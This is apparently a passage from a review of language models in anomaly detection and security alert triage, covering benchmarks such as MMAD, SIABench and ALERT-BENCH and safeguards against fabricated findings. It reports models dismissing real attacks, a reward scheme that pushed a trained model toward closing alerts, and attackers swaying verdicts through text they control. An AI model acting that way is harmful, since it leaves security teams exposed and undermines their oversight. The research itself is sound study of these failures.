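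The public collections also leave out much of what makes monitoring difficult. According to the review, they only partly reflect:

- failures that develop through a long chain of causes
- streams that mix logs from several sources
- software that changes quickly
- privacy restrictions on what a model may read
- the need to check logs against support tickets, performance measurements and code.

A high score on HDFS therefore says little about how a model would cope with a new release of a company's own software.

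In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) generated their own login activity instead of using public datasets. They attacked a monitored Linux machine from another machine on a closed network, then condensed hundreds of events into 75 scenarios, 51 of them anomalous. Three language models classified each scenario. The baselines were Wazuh, which matches events against fixed rules, and OpenSearch Anomaly Detection, which looks for statistical departures from past activity.

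| Detector | Anomalies found (of 51) | False alarms (of 24 normal cases) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 2 | 95.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 1 | 97.2% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 0 | 100% | 31.4% |
| Wazuh | 16 | 1 | 94.1% | 31.4% |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 0 | 100% | 25.5% |

The gap was widest in borderline cases, such as several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address. Llama detected 16 of these 20 cases, Wazuh 4 and OpenSearch 3. GPT-OSS's low recall was mostly due to formatting. It gave a valid answer for only 22 scenarios, and the researchers counted an anomaly as missed if the answer was invalid. It detected 16 of the 17 anomalies for which it gave a valid answer.

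The result is promising for language models, but the comparison favours them. The models were given a written description of each scenario instead of the raw log, so a person had already picked out and grouped the related events, while Wazuh and OpenSearch worked from the events themselves. The prompt also listed seven signs of suspicious behaviour to look for.

The precision is also high partly because about two-thirds of the cases were anomalies. Llama flagged 2 of the 24 normal cases, or 8.3%. If only 1% of cases were anomalies, the same error rates would give a precision of about 10%. With so few normal cases, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 27%, a range too wide to predict an analyst's workload.

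### Photographs of manufactured products

MMAD is a benchmark for industrial inspection with seven kinds of question about photographs of products. In its standard setting, the model also receives a photograph of a normal item for comparison. In *AD-Copilot*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used MMAD to compare general-purpose models with their own AD-Copilot model, trained on more than 620,000 industrial samples. The reasoning version of AD-Copilot averaged 82% across the seven kinds of question, compared with 79% for ordinary people and 87% for experts.

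The models did much worse at judging whether the item has a defect. Scores are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective items flagged and the share of normal items passed, so guessing would score 50%. Experts scored 95%, ordinary people 87% and AD-Copilot 74%. The general-purpose models ranged from 56% to 73%, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at 69%. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help the general-purpose models tested with and without it. It lowered Seed1.5-VL's score from 65% to 56% and Qwen3-VL's from 69% to 56%.

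The overall average is higher because it includes easier tasks such as identifying the product, where GPT-4o scored 95%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difficulty with defects to how these models process images. A model encodes the photographs of the normal item and the inspected item separately, and can compare them only afterwards, as it reasons in language. This process is likely to preserve an obvious hole but may lose a faint scratch, so the photograph of the normal item helps less than one would expect.

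Two newer tests support the same conclusion. In MMAD-BBox, an extension that Jiang and colleagues built, the model must draw a box around the defect. Its score is the area shared by the drawn and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover. The best general-purpose model averaged 17% and AD-Copilot 25%. On UniPCB, a benchmark of printed circuit boards, AD-Copilot averaged 61% across tasks, compared with 48–56% for the other models.

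Measuring how often models report defects on normal items requires separate error rates for normal and defective items. In *EAGLE*, Peng, Huang and Choi (2026) give precision, recall and balanced accuracy for several models on three image collections. They also tested PatchCore, a conventional detector that stores features of small patches from normal photographs and flags an image if any of its patches differs too much from all the stored ones. The last column of the table, the share of normal items flagged, is calculated from their figures as 1 + recall − 2 × balanced accuracy.

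| Collection | Detector | Precision | Recall | Normal items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | PatchCore | 97% | 96% | 12% |
| MVTec-AD | LLaVA-1.5 | 79% | 72% | 49% |
| MVTec-AD | LLaVA-NeXT | 99.5% | 40% | 1% |
| VisA | PatchCore | 96% | 80% | 4% |
| VisA | LLaVA-1.5 | 75% | 27% | 10% |
| VisA | LLaVA-NeXT | 81% | 19% | 1% |
| RAD | PatchCore | 99% | 95% | 6% |
| RAD | LLaVA-1.5 | 88% | 31% | 7% |
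| RAD | LLaVA-NeXT | 100% | 67% | 0% |

LLaVA-1.5 reported defects in about half of the normal items in MVTec-AD, but in only 7–10% of those in the other two collections. LLaVA-NeXT almost never flagged a normal item, but it missed between a third and four-fifths of the defects. The more recent MiniCPM-V 4.5 missed 48% of defects in RAD and flagged 8% of normal items.

Peng and colleagues then included PatchCore's result in the language models' prompts. LLaVA-1.5's balanced accuracy rose to within one percentage point of PatchCore's on all three collections. On RAD, its four scores were identical to PatchCore's, which suggests that LLaVA-1.5 was mostly repeating PatchCore's result. It could still describe the defect, but it contributed little to finding it.

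### Unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs require a different kind of judgment because the system has no normal version of the item to compare them with. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi et al., 2023) examined robots facing familiar objects in misleading combinations. For example, a truck carrying unlit traffic lights may confuse a self-driving car that recognises the lights but not that they are being transported. In the study, an object detector turned the camera image into a text description, and a language model judged whether anything in the scene could cause trouble.

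Researchers tested this approach on a simple driving system and a robot that moves objects, and found that the model's judgments broadly agreed with human reasoning. However, as with the captioned video described earlier, the language model never received anything the detector missed.

In 2024, Sinha and colleagues divided a robot's handling of anomalies into two stages. A fast classifier compares a numerical representation of the current scene with representations of normal experience. If the scene is unusual, a language model then reasons more slowly about whether the robot should change its plan. The fast classifier detected anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned in text, even when a fairly small language model supplied the representations.

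Logs pose a similar problem when a software upgrade introduces new messages. Henshaw and Karmakar describe a 2024 study by Hadadi and colleagues, who tested GPT models on logs from different versions of the same software. A fine-tuned GPT-3 did slightly better than conventional supervised detectors, and its lead became more noticeable as the logs changed, but the practical benefit wasn't clear in every case.

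### Which error dominates, and whether newer models help

On photographs, missed defects are usually a larger problem than false alarms, with LLaVA-1.5 on MVTec-AD as the main exception. In telemetry with many variables, models raise false alarms over healthy sensors and flag real faults only intermittently. In the login study, the language models missed more anomalies than they raised false alarms, but false alarms would outnumber misses where nearly all activity is normal. The balance can also change with the prompt or the dataset, as it did for Qwen3 and GPT-3.5, so a team can't assume that a model will show the same balance on the team's data as on a benchmark.

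The evidence that newer models have closed the gap is weak. On MMAD's defect question, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 69%, while the older 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 71%. But the general-purpose models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Size alone doesn't seem to help with time series either. Hermary and colleagues used language models only to turn sensor readings into numerical features, which they passed to Isolation Forest, a conventional method that picks out points that are easy to separate from the rest. The features generally worked better than the raw readings, but untrained models with random weights often matched or beat trained ones. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 also beat the 7-billion-parameter version under two of the three ways of encoding the readings. The benefit seems to come largely from the models'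 architecture rather than from what they learned about language.

In *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by running four earlier methods on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than those methods were built for. Across three collections of web and server measurements, SigLLM had an average F1 of 31%, and LLMAD, the best of the four, had 46%. The best of the eight conventional methods also scored 46%, and Isolation Forest scored 41%. LLMAD scored well above the conventional methods on Yahoo's data, much of which is synthetic, but well below the best of them on KPI, a collection of real operational measurements.

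Kang and colleagues' own system, SAGE, did considerably better, averaging 66%. It uses the same model but gives it statistical tools. Four specialised agents look for isolated spikes, lasting shifts, changes in seasonal patterns and distorted shapes, and another agent weighs their findings. SAGE handles only one variable at a time. To save money, the researchers tested it on only 5% of each series in two of the three collections. Much of its advantage seems to come from the tools. Without them, its score on the Yahoo data fell from 80% to 35%, lower than Isolation Forest's 51%.

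## What happens when a language model decides which alerts people see?

In alert triage, another system flags something suspicious and the language model decides whether a person will look at it. In a security operations centre (SOC), junior staff known as tier-1 analysts usually do this job, closing harmless alerts and passing the rest to more experienced colleagues. Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025) write in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* that SOCs want to automate triage because the volume of alerts exhausts analysts, false alarms hide genuine attacks, and there are too few security staff. They cite industry estimates that put the worldwide shortage at 1.8 to 4 million people.

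A model can do much more harm by dismissing a real attack than by escalating a harmless alert. If it escalates a harmless alert, an analyst looks at it for a few minutes, finds nothing and closes it, so the mistake tends to get corrected. If it dismisses a real attack, nobody may ever look at that alert again, and the attacker can carry on.

Missed attacks are hard to count when a model decides which alerts people see. A security operations center learns its false-alarm rate from daily work, since analysts see every needless escalation. It can learn its miss rate only by reopening closed alerts or waiting for damage to appear. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal misses, because most alerts are harmless and a model that dismissed them all would nearly always be right.

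### When the model has the evidence in front of it

Researchers can count both mistakes if they already know which alerts come from attacks. The simplest test of this kind gives the model the evidence along with the alert. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes SIABench, a benchmark in which the model receives an alert from a network intrusion detector and a recording of the traffic around it. The model can run analysis tools on the recording before deciding whether the alert is real. The table combines the benchmark's two collections, which contain 55 real attacks and 80 false alarms.

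| Model | Attacks dismissed (of 55) | False alarms escalated (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate model, with 98% of verdicts correct on one collection and 97.1% on the other, compared with 75% and 51.4% for GPT-4o-mini. However, accuracy gives equal weight to missed attacks and false alarms, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet dismissed two fewer attacks than GPT-5. That difference is too small to show which model is safer, but a SOC that cares most about missed attacks could reasonably prefer Claude despite its lower accuracy.

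SIABench also includes 25 longer investigations with 229 questions. For most models, Jajodia and colleagues listed the three main causes of failure. Hallucination was among them only for o3-mini and the two smaller Llama 3.1 models. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed mostly because they ran wrong commands or because an early mistake led to wrong answers later.

These results suggest that recent models can judge an alert well when given the relevant evidence. A tier-1 analyst usually receives only the alert and has to decide what else to look up and when to stop.

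### When the model has to find the evidence

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, to test this harder task. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a company network through Wazuh, the rule-based tool that Henshaw and Karmakar used as a baseline. The recording includes a multi-stage attack, with labels showing which events belong to it. For each alert, the model could fetch related alerts, search for a user or network address, count alerts over a period, look for unusual patterns and look up the machine involved. It then had to escalate or dismiss the alert.

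The sample contained 1,247 alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 from ordinary activity such as mail logins. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, investigated all of them under five ways of organising its reasoning:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and gives a verdict in a single pass.
- ReAct, which Riddell and colleagues also tested, makes up to five searches, each guided by the last.
- Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
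- Self-Refine reaches a verdict, then criticises and revises it.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) reaches a verdict, then writes and answers checking questions before revising it.

The table shows the mistakes in each direction. Some of the counts are calculated from the scores in the study.

| Approach | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Miss rate | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
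| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 40.4% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 115 | 51.1% | 65 |
| ReAct | 116 | 51.6% | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | 122 | 54.2% | 3 |
| CoVe | 158 | 70.2% | 69 |

All five approaches mostly made the more harmful kind of error, dismissing real attacks. Even CoVe escalated only 7% of harmless alerts, but it dismissed 70% of the attack alerts. More computation didn't improve the results. Direct-Prompt did best with about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per alert, while CoVe processed more than 33,000 and did worst.

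The evidence needed to recognise an attack was usually available. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were caught by at least one of the five approaches and 26 by none. Three attack alerts were practically impossible to recognise from their content, because an otherwise identical log line also appeared in harmless activity.

### Why the model dismissed real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues examined the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three patterns.

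The model often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. When its searches returned no records, ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. This inference is unsupported because an empty result shows only that one search found nothing. An attacker scanning a website may request hundreds of different pages, so a search for one of those pages can come back empty even though a search for the attacker's address would reveal the whole scan.

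Across the five approaches, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. About 82% of these dismissals were correct, but 82% of all alerts in the sample were harmless, so finding no records was almost no evidence that an alert was safe.

The model became less accurate when it reviewed its own verdicts. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and CoVe corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. After Self-Refine's review, the model escalated more harmless alerts (65, up from 8), while after CoVe's it caught fewer attack alerts (67, down from 121). In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted the ones it already had.

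The model also did not investigate any more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a dismissal is usually final. The number of searches before dismissals and before escalations differed by at most 25%. In four of the five approaches, fewer searches returned records before a dismissal than before an escalation. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing and 1.24 before escalating.

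These patterns are associations, and some attacks may leave few records however the model searches. But a comparison of Direct-Prompt and ReAct suggests that the way a model searches also affects how many attacks it misses. On the 120 attack alerts where both found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct missed more attacks overall largely because it ended up with no records much more often.

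### A redesign that makes dismissal harder

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which divides the work among three language-model roles and an ordinary program. It handles an alert as follows:

1. The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and requests searches, up to five per round.
2. The Executor, the ordinary program, runs each search and adds the result to a permanent record. It distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.
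3. The Strategist commits to a verdict, cites the entries that support it and states its confidence. Once it has used all five searches, it must commit.
4. The Adversary, another instance of the model, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks that the cited facts appear in the record. It then looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict, or for missing evidence that could change it.
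5. The Judge, a third instance, weighs the verdict and the challenge against the record. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate. To dismiss, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.
6. If important evidence is missing, the Judge names it and starts another round. In the third round, it must decide.

In one case, a mail account had logged in seven times in three minutes, and the Strategist proposed escalating it as an automated attack. The Adversary pointed out that the record contained no failed logins and no connection from outside the company, which fits a mail program reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

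With the same model and the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless ones. It now made more searches before dismissing an alert (4.8 on average) than before escalating one (2.3).

AIDA escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Since 18.0% of the sample came from the attack, even a perfect system would have escalated almost as many. We therefore can't use the 18.4% figure to predict the workload in a SOC where attacks are rarer. If 10 of 10,000 daily alerts were attacks, AIDA's error rates would produce about 117 false alarms a day. At the study's cost of about $0.11 per alert, processing all 10,000 alerts would cost roughly $1,100 a day.

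Despite what the design suggests, the debate between the roles reduced false alarms but not missed attacks. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly preventing a harmless alert from being escalated. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist had dismissed, and it never triggered a second round. Without the debate, AIDA would have missed the same 7 attack alerts and raised 43 false alarms instead of 12.

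A separate test on 300 alerts supports this reading. The Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, with less than a fifth of the tokens. Its prompt includes instructions to treat a missed attack as far worse than a needless escalation, to try other searches when the first ones find little, and not to take a lack of related events as proof that an alert is harmless. The experiments don't separate the effect of these instructions from the effect of the Strategist's other features. But telling the model that missed attacks are far worse than needless escalations would be an easy first step for any SOC.

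The choice of model mattered at least as much as the design. On the same 300 alerts, AIDA with Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's error counts, while AIDA with Llama 3.1 8B missed 49 of the 54 attack alerts. Model size was a poor predictor of performance, as GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 attack alerts despite being more than ten times as large as the Qwen model.

### A simple rule that scores as well

These results need some caution because two Wazuh detection rules produced only attack alerts in the ALERT-BENCH sample. One, which fires when a web server returns a "bad request" error, produced 187 alerts. The other, which fires on repeated errors of this kind from one source, produced 33.

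A one-line program that escalated alerts from these two rules and dismissed everything else would therefore catch 220 of the 225 attack alerts, or 97.8%, with no false alarms. AIDA caught 218, with 12 false alarms.

The comparison is unfair to AIDA in one respect, because nobody could have chosen those two rules without seeing the answers. The program would also be useless in a company where harmless software triggers the same errors. But the comparison shows that the benchmark barely tests the hardest part of triage, telling an attack from harmless activity that sets off the same rule. A system could score very well on this sample just by treating web-server errors as hostile.

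AIDA may have benefited from this. Its prompts advise the model to escalate signs of scanning even when no other evidence supports them, and the researchers adjusted those prompts using 170 other alerts from the same recording. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 web-scanning alerts but only one of the five others, which are too few to measure how well it handles other kinds of alerts. Three of its seven misses were the alerts whose log lines also occur in harmless activity.

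AIDA's results on a second recording are somewhat reassuring. This recording includes password cracking and data theft as well as scanning, and only 5.9% of its 337 sampled alerts came from attacks. With its prompts unchanged, AIDA missed 1 of the 20 attack alerts and raised 2 false alarms. It missed the alert through a familiar mistake. The Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once in a scan and found nothing beyond the original alert, and neither the Adversary nor the Judge objected. Both recordings come from the same family of datasets, so AIDA still needs a test on another organisation's alerts.

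The concentration of alerts also means that the share of attacks missed could be lower than the 40% to 70% of attack alerts missed. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scan in one campaign, and an analyst who received half of the alerts from a scan would probably still discover it.

### Counting lost attacks

Canale's simulation study counts both. An attack in the simulated computing fleet can raise several alerts, and Canale treats the attack as lost only if the model leaves none of them open.

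In the first experiment, conventional detectors found 39 of 73 attacks over a day and a half, along with 32.7 false alarms a day. The language model then judged every alert. In 59 of the alerts, the events it received included part of an attack. Canale tested Gemini 4 and a smaller, cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Triage method | False alarms per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost (of 39) |
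|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | – | – |
| Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, which would make them attractive to an overworked security operations center. They also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed an attack, and 12 to 17 of the attacks that the detectors had found disappeared from the analysts' queue. With search tools, Gemini 4 removed 9 attacks from the queue, fewer than without them, but it let through nearly three times as many false alarms.

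The models wrongly dismissed these attacks without fabricating evidence. They had to cite the events behind each verdict, and every event they cited was in their input. On real attacks, 56–68% of the cited events belonged to the attack, so the models had identified relevant evidence but judged it harmless. A check for invented events would not have caught any of these errors.

Canale also simulated what would happen if the model could act on its verdicts by isolating a suspicious account or machine. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, typically in 28.7 minutes, and did 76 reviews a day. Automatic action cut the typical time to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to 6 a day, but it contained only 17 attacks. The model took about 16 actions a day, 2 of them against harmless activity.

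### How training can encourage dismissal

The scoring used in training can make a model more likely to dismiss alerts, much as the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise encourage guessing. Canale trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled alerts and then used reinforcement learning to reward good verdicts. The model earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and nothing for sending it for review. When the alert was for an attack, the model lost 1 point for closing it and earned half a point for sending it for review.

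If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p points on average, and sending it for review earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more when p is below 40%. Few security teams would want to close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. If missing an attack is a hundred times as bad as having to do a review, closing makes sense only when p is below 1%.

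Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types that it had not seen in training. After reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six training runs. The reward is a plausible explanation for the increase, but Canale couldn't confirm it, and a fivefold penalty for closing an attack had mixed results. Training for longer on the labelled alerts reduced the share to 13%.

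### Limiting what the model may close

Canale's proposed solution is a fixed policy that determines, before the model sees an alert, whether the model has the authority to close it. The policy depends on a risk score that conventional software calculates for each person, machine or service. Each new warning sign raises the score from r to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

where w is the weight of the sign, which is lower for rules that fire often. Two signs with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 give a risk of 0.8, and a third with a weight of 0.5 raises it to 0.9. Part of the risk also spreads to linked accounts and machines, so one attack often raises several alerts.

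The complete system then works in this order:

1. Rare and severe signs, such as a program breaking out of its isolated environment, go straight to analysts.
2. Any other alert with a risk of 0.9 or more also goes to analysts, and the model never judges it.
3. Gemini 4 judges the remaining alerts. It can close one only if its verdict is "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.
4. Every alert that Gemini 4 doesn't close goes to an analyst.

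Canale tested the system on three simulated worlds, then generated three fresh ones after fixing its settings.

| Test | Attacks detected | Sent to analysts whatever the model's verdict | Left to the model | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three worlds | 127 of 209 | 102 | 25 | 0 |
| Three fresh worlds | 128 of 216 | 105 | 23 | 4 |

In both tests, Gemini 4 reduced false alarms to 5.8 a day, from 17.8 in the first worlds and 20.0 in the fresh ones. It lost no attacks in the first worlds but lost some in the fresh ones. The first result came from only 25 cases, so a true loss rate of 10% could still have produced it. Over all six worlds, the model lost 4 of the 48 attacks left for it to judge, or about 8%.

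In the first three worlds, the model still wrongly closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. Much of the protection therefore came from the conventional detectors. In one world, Gemini 4 preserved 37% of all attacks when it worked behind the first experiment's simpler detectors and 67% behind the improved ones, with the same number of false alarms. The limits on closing alerts made a smaller difference. Without them, Gemini 4 would have lost 4 attacks in the first three worlds instead of none.

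The confidence requirement is the weakest part of the policy because it relies on the model's estimate of its own confidence. When Canale replaced Gemini 4 with the small model as it was before its longer training, the small model output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the requirement never stopped it from closing an alert. It missed 15 of the 25 attacks left to it. The risk limit doesn't have this weakness, since the model has no influence on the risk score. Attackers can also sway a model's verdict through text they control, which is another reason to base the limit on something other than the model's judgment.

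The simulation probably makes the whole system look better than it would in real use. Every part of the simulated fleet keeps complete logs, and an organisation of 200 people faces about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real one would. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which come from a single source, Canale's detectors found the staged attackers only once within a limit of 100 false alarms a day.

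The larger gap was in detecting unfamiliar types of attack. Canale wrote ten of the attack types after tuning the detection rules. In the first three worlds, the system detected 113 of 128 attacks of the older types (88%) but only 14 of 81 of the newer types (17%). Gemini 4 changed neither figure. The system missed the other 67 newer attacks before triage began, so limiting which alerts the model may close could not have helped catch them.

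## Which technical measures reduce fabricated findings before a person sees them?

Ordinary software can catch most invented evidence by checking, for example, whether a quoted log line is in the log. Wrong conclusions from real evidence are much harder to catch, and every measure below misses some. Some measures check the model's finished answer, some look for signs of uncertainty, and others keep the model from judging individual inputs.

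### Checking citations

The simplest measure is to tell the model to quote its evidence. In *ASTRA* (2026), a system for resolving support tickets about wireless network equipment, the prompt requires the model to quote at least one log line for every finding and allows it to answer "not determinable from logs" when in doubt. This gives the model an alternative to guessing, but the model can still invent a quotation to support a fabricated finding.

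*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) adds a check in software, for bank alerts about possible money laundering:

1. Software collects the evidence for an alert, such as transactions, customer details and similar past cases, and gives each item a fixed identifier.
2. The model writes its assessment. Every paragraph must cite at least one identifier, and the model must separate supporting evidence from contradicting or missing evidence.
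3. A verifier confirms that every cited identifier exists in the collection.
4. If the check fails, the model has to repair its assessment.

Such a check takes almost no computing time, but it doesn't confirm that a record supports the claim. A model could cite a real transfer of $9,000 and give the amount as $90,000. To catch this error, the software must also compare each quotation and number with the cited record, much as Klymenko's check compared numbers with the supplied facts.

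Even then, a model can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate citations, as Canale's models did when they closed alerts for real attacks.

The annotation instructions that Riddell and colleagues used suggest how much is left to check. Annotators first look for the evidence behind a hypothesis. If it doesn't exist, they record a fabrication and stop. Otherwise, they look for other kinds of failure. Software could detect some of these, for example by comparing timestamps or checking that the system map contains the connections the model relied on. Deciding whether the evidence is sufficient takes more judgement, because it also requires ruling out other causes.

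*HESP* (2026) automates part of that judgement in an alert-triage agent. The agent's planner can conclude only if its proposed cause scores at least 0.8 and at least one cited observation of the system's current state supports it. Otherwise, the software rejects the conclusion and returns it to the planner as feedback. In one example, an exposed administration panel reached 0.966 after three probes, and the software accepted it as the cause. A rule like this needs a description of the evidence each cause produces, so it is unlikely to help with a fault nobody has described.

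Citation checks are weakest when a model dismisses an alert, because the model has no log line to quote for something that didn't happen. Software can confirm only that a search ran and returned nothing, and AIDA's permanent record makes that check possible.

A source may also contain a false reassurance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) studies language models that audit code for security flaws using notes from a static-analysis tool, which analyzes code without running it. The paper finds that the models tend to check the tool's warnings but accept its guarantees of safety, even when these are wrong. A citation check would pass a false guarantee because it does appear in the input.

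The paper recommends having the model check the notes against the code in a separate call. This doubles the number of calls, although the extra ones are short. The check is more promising than the self-review that failed in Tsegai and colleagues' tests, because the model compares the notes with the code instead of reconsidering its own judgment.

### Comparing several answers

In repeated sampling, a system sends the model the same question several times and accepts only answers that recur. This helps because a model that invents a detail may invent a different one the next time.

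Dai and colleagues applied the idea in 2023 to the descriptions that a language model writes for CLIP, such as the list that gave hens a "featherless head". Their method calculates a confidence score for each class:

1. The model writes n separate lists of features for the class.
2. CLIP uses each list to retrieve the 50 best-matching photographs from a fixed set of 50,000.
3. Two lists agree if the cosine similarity between their sets of photographs is above 0.9. With 50 photographs in each set, this means that they share at least 46.
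4. Software groups the lists that agree. The confidence score is p = |s*| / n, where |s*| is the size of the largest group.
5. If p is at least 0.5, the detector uses the descriptions. Otherwise, it uses only the name of the class.

For example, if six of ten lists for "hen" agreed, the score would be 0.6 and the detector would use the descriptions. If the largest group that agreed had only four lists, the detector would use the word "hen" instead. Comparing photographs rather than wording allows two lists to count as agreeing even if they describe the same bird in different words.

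Dai and colleagues measured the share of unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) photographs that the detector accepted as familiar when its cutoff let through 95% of the familiar ones. A lower share is better. The familiar photographs came from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the figures are averages over four collections of unfamiliar photographs.

| Version | Unfamiliar photographs accepted |
|---|---|
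| Class names only (an earlier method) | 42.7% |
| Full method without the confidence check | 47.9% |
| Full method | 37.7% |

The check made the descriptions useful; without it, they did more harm than good. It also worked better than three alternatives: using the model's word probabilities (40.8%), relying on its most frequent answer (41.6%) and asking it to judge its own descriptions (40.8%).

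The method can remove only fabrications that vary from list to list. If the model described hens as having featherless heads in every list, the lists would retrieve similar photographs and the false description would receive a high confidence score.

### When the samples share an error

Such repeated errors are common enough in images that hundreds of thousands can be collected. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched a huge collection of web images for photographs in which a model reports an object that isn't there. For each of 380 objects, it started with texts and computer-generated images likely to mislead the model, then retrieved similar real photographs. It kept a photograph if the model answered "yes" to "Can you see this object?" but a separate object detector found no sign of it. It then looked for more photographs like that one to check whether the error recurred.

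Across three models, the search found more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 clusters. Some errors have an obvious source, such as reporting a cello in pictures of sheet music, but others are stranger, such as reporting a leopard in pictures of beads. Augustin and colleagues inspected a sample of the images for one model and found that only 5.2% contained the object, while another 7.8% were ambiguous.

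Rewording the question often didn't help. Across 11 wordings, the three models still reported the missing object as present in 72% to 82% of cases on average. In a monitoring system, the same kind of error could cause a false alarm, if the model reports a person in an empty restricted area, or a missed anomaly, if it reports a safety guard on a machine that has lost one.

Voting fails on inputs that usually mislead the model, because it strengthens whatever answer the model usually gives. Suppose that software takes the majority answer from five independent attempts at a photograph. If the model is wrong on 20% of attempts, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time, but if it is wrong on 80% of attempts, the majority will be wrong about 94% of the time.

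Asking a different model helps more. On photographs that had fooled one of the three original models, the average error rate of other models ranged from 11% for Llama 3.2 to 60% for a model that used CLIP to process images. Replacing CLIP with another image encoder reduced that model's error rate to 43%, but the new version also recognised fewer objects that were present. Model size made little difference, with error rates of 19% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL and 18% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

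However, quite different models can make some of the same errors. Augustin and colleagues built a test from photographs in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 had reported an object that wasn't there. GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't used to choose the photographs, reported the same missing object in 23% of them. The rate would be much lower on ordinary images, because these were chosen for being misleading. But the result shows that agreement between two models from different companies doesn't prove that an object is there.

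### Measuring uncertainty and abstaining

A system can also use disagreement to decide when to withhold a verdict. *ALARM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for home security cameras, where it is often debatable whether an event is anomalous. Five models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families each describe a video, reason about it and give a first verdict. They then read a set of expert rules, such as one that treats an unsupervised child outdoors as an anomaly, and give a final verdict.

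The uncertainty score combines three measurements:

S = α₁S_data + α₂S_task + α₃S_ref

S_data measures how much the models' descriptions differ, S_task measures how much their reasoning differs, and S_ref measures how likely they are to change their verdicts after reading the rules. The researchers choose the weights α that give the best accuracy on training data. If the combined score S is above a threshold, the system abstains and can send the video to a person; otherwise, it uses the majority verdict.

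Abstaining at random would also reduce the number of machine errors if the person were more accurate than the models, so Zhang and colleagues compare their method with random abstention. They prove that the two error rates are related as follows:

R_score = R_random + Cov(P(wrong), kept)

Here P(wrong) is the probability that the models are wrong about a case, and "kept" is 1 if the system decides the case itself and 0 if it abstains. The covariance is negative when the system tends to keep the cases the models get right. If the score has no relation to the errors, the covariance is zero and the elaborate method does no better than chance.

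The test used 1,203 videos, including 91 that even people found hard to classify. Both methods abstained on 5% of them, and the table gives the results for the rest.

| Measure | Random abstention | ALARM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Recall | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy on ambiguous videos | 61.8% | 71.2% |

The overall gain looks small because the system abstained on only about 60 videos. The accuracy figures suggest that the models had misclassified about 70% of these, compared with 18% of a random selection. But the models made about 220 errors in total, so abstention removed only about a fifth of them. In the other 180 or so, the uncertainty score was too low to trigger abstention.

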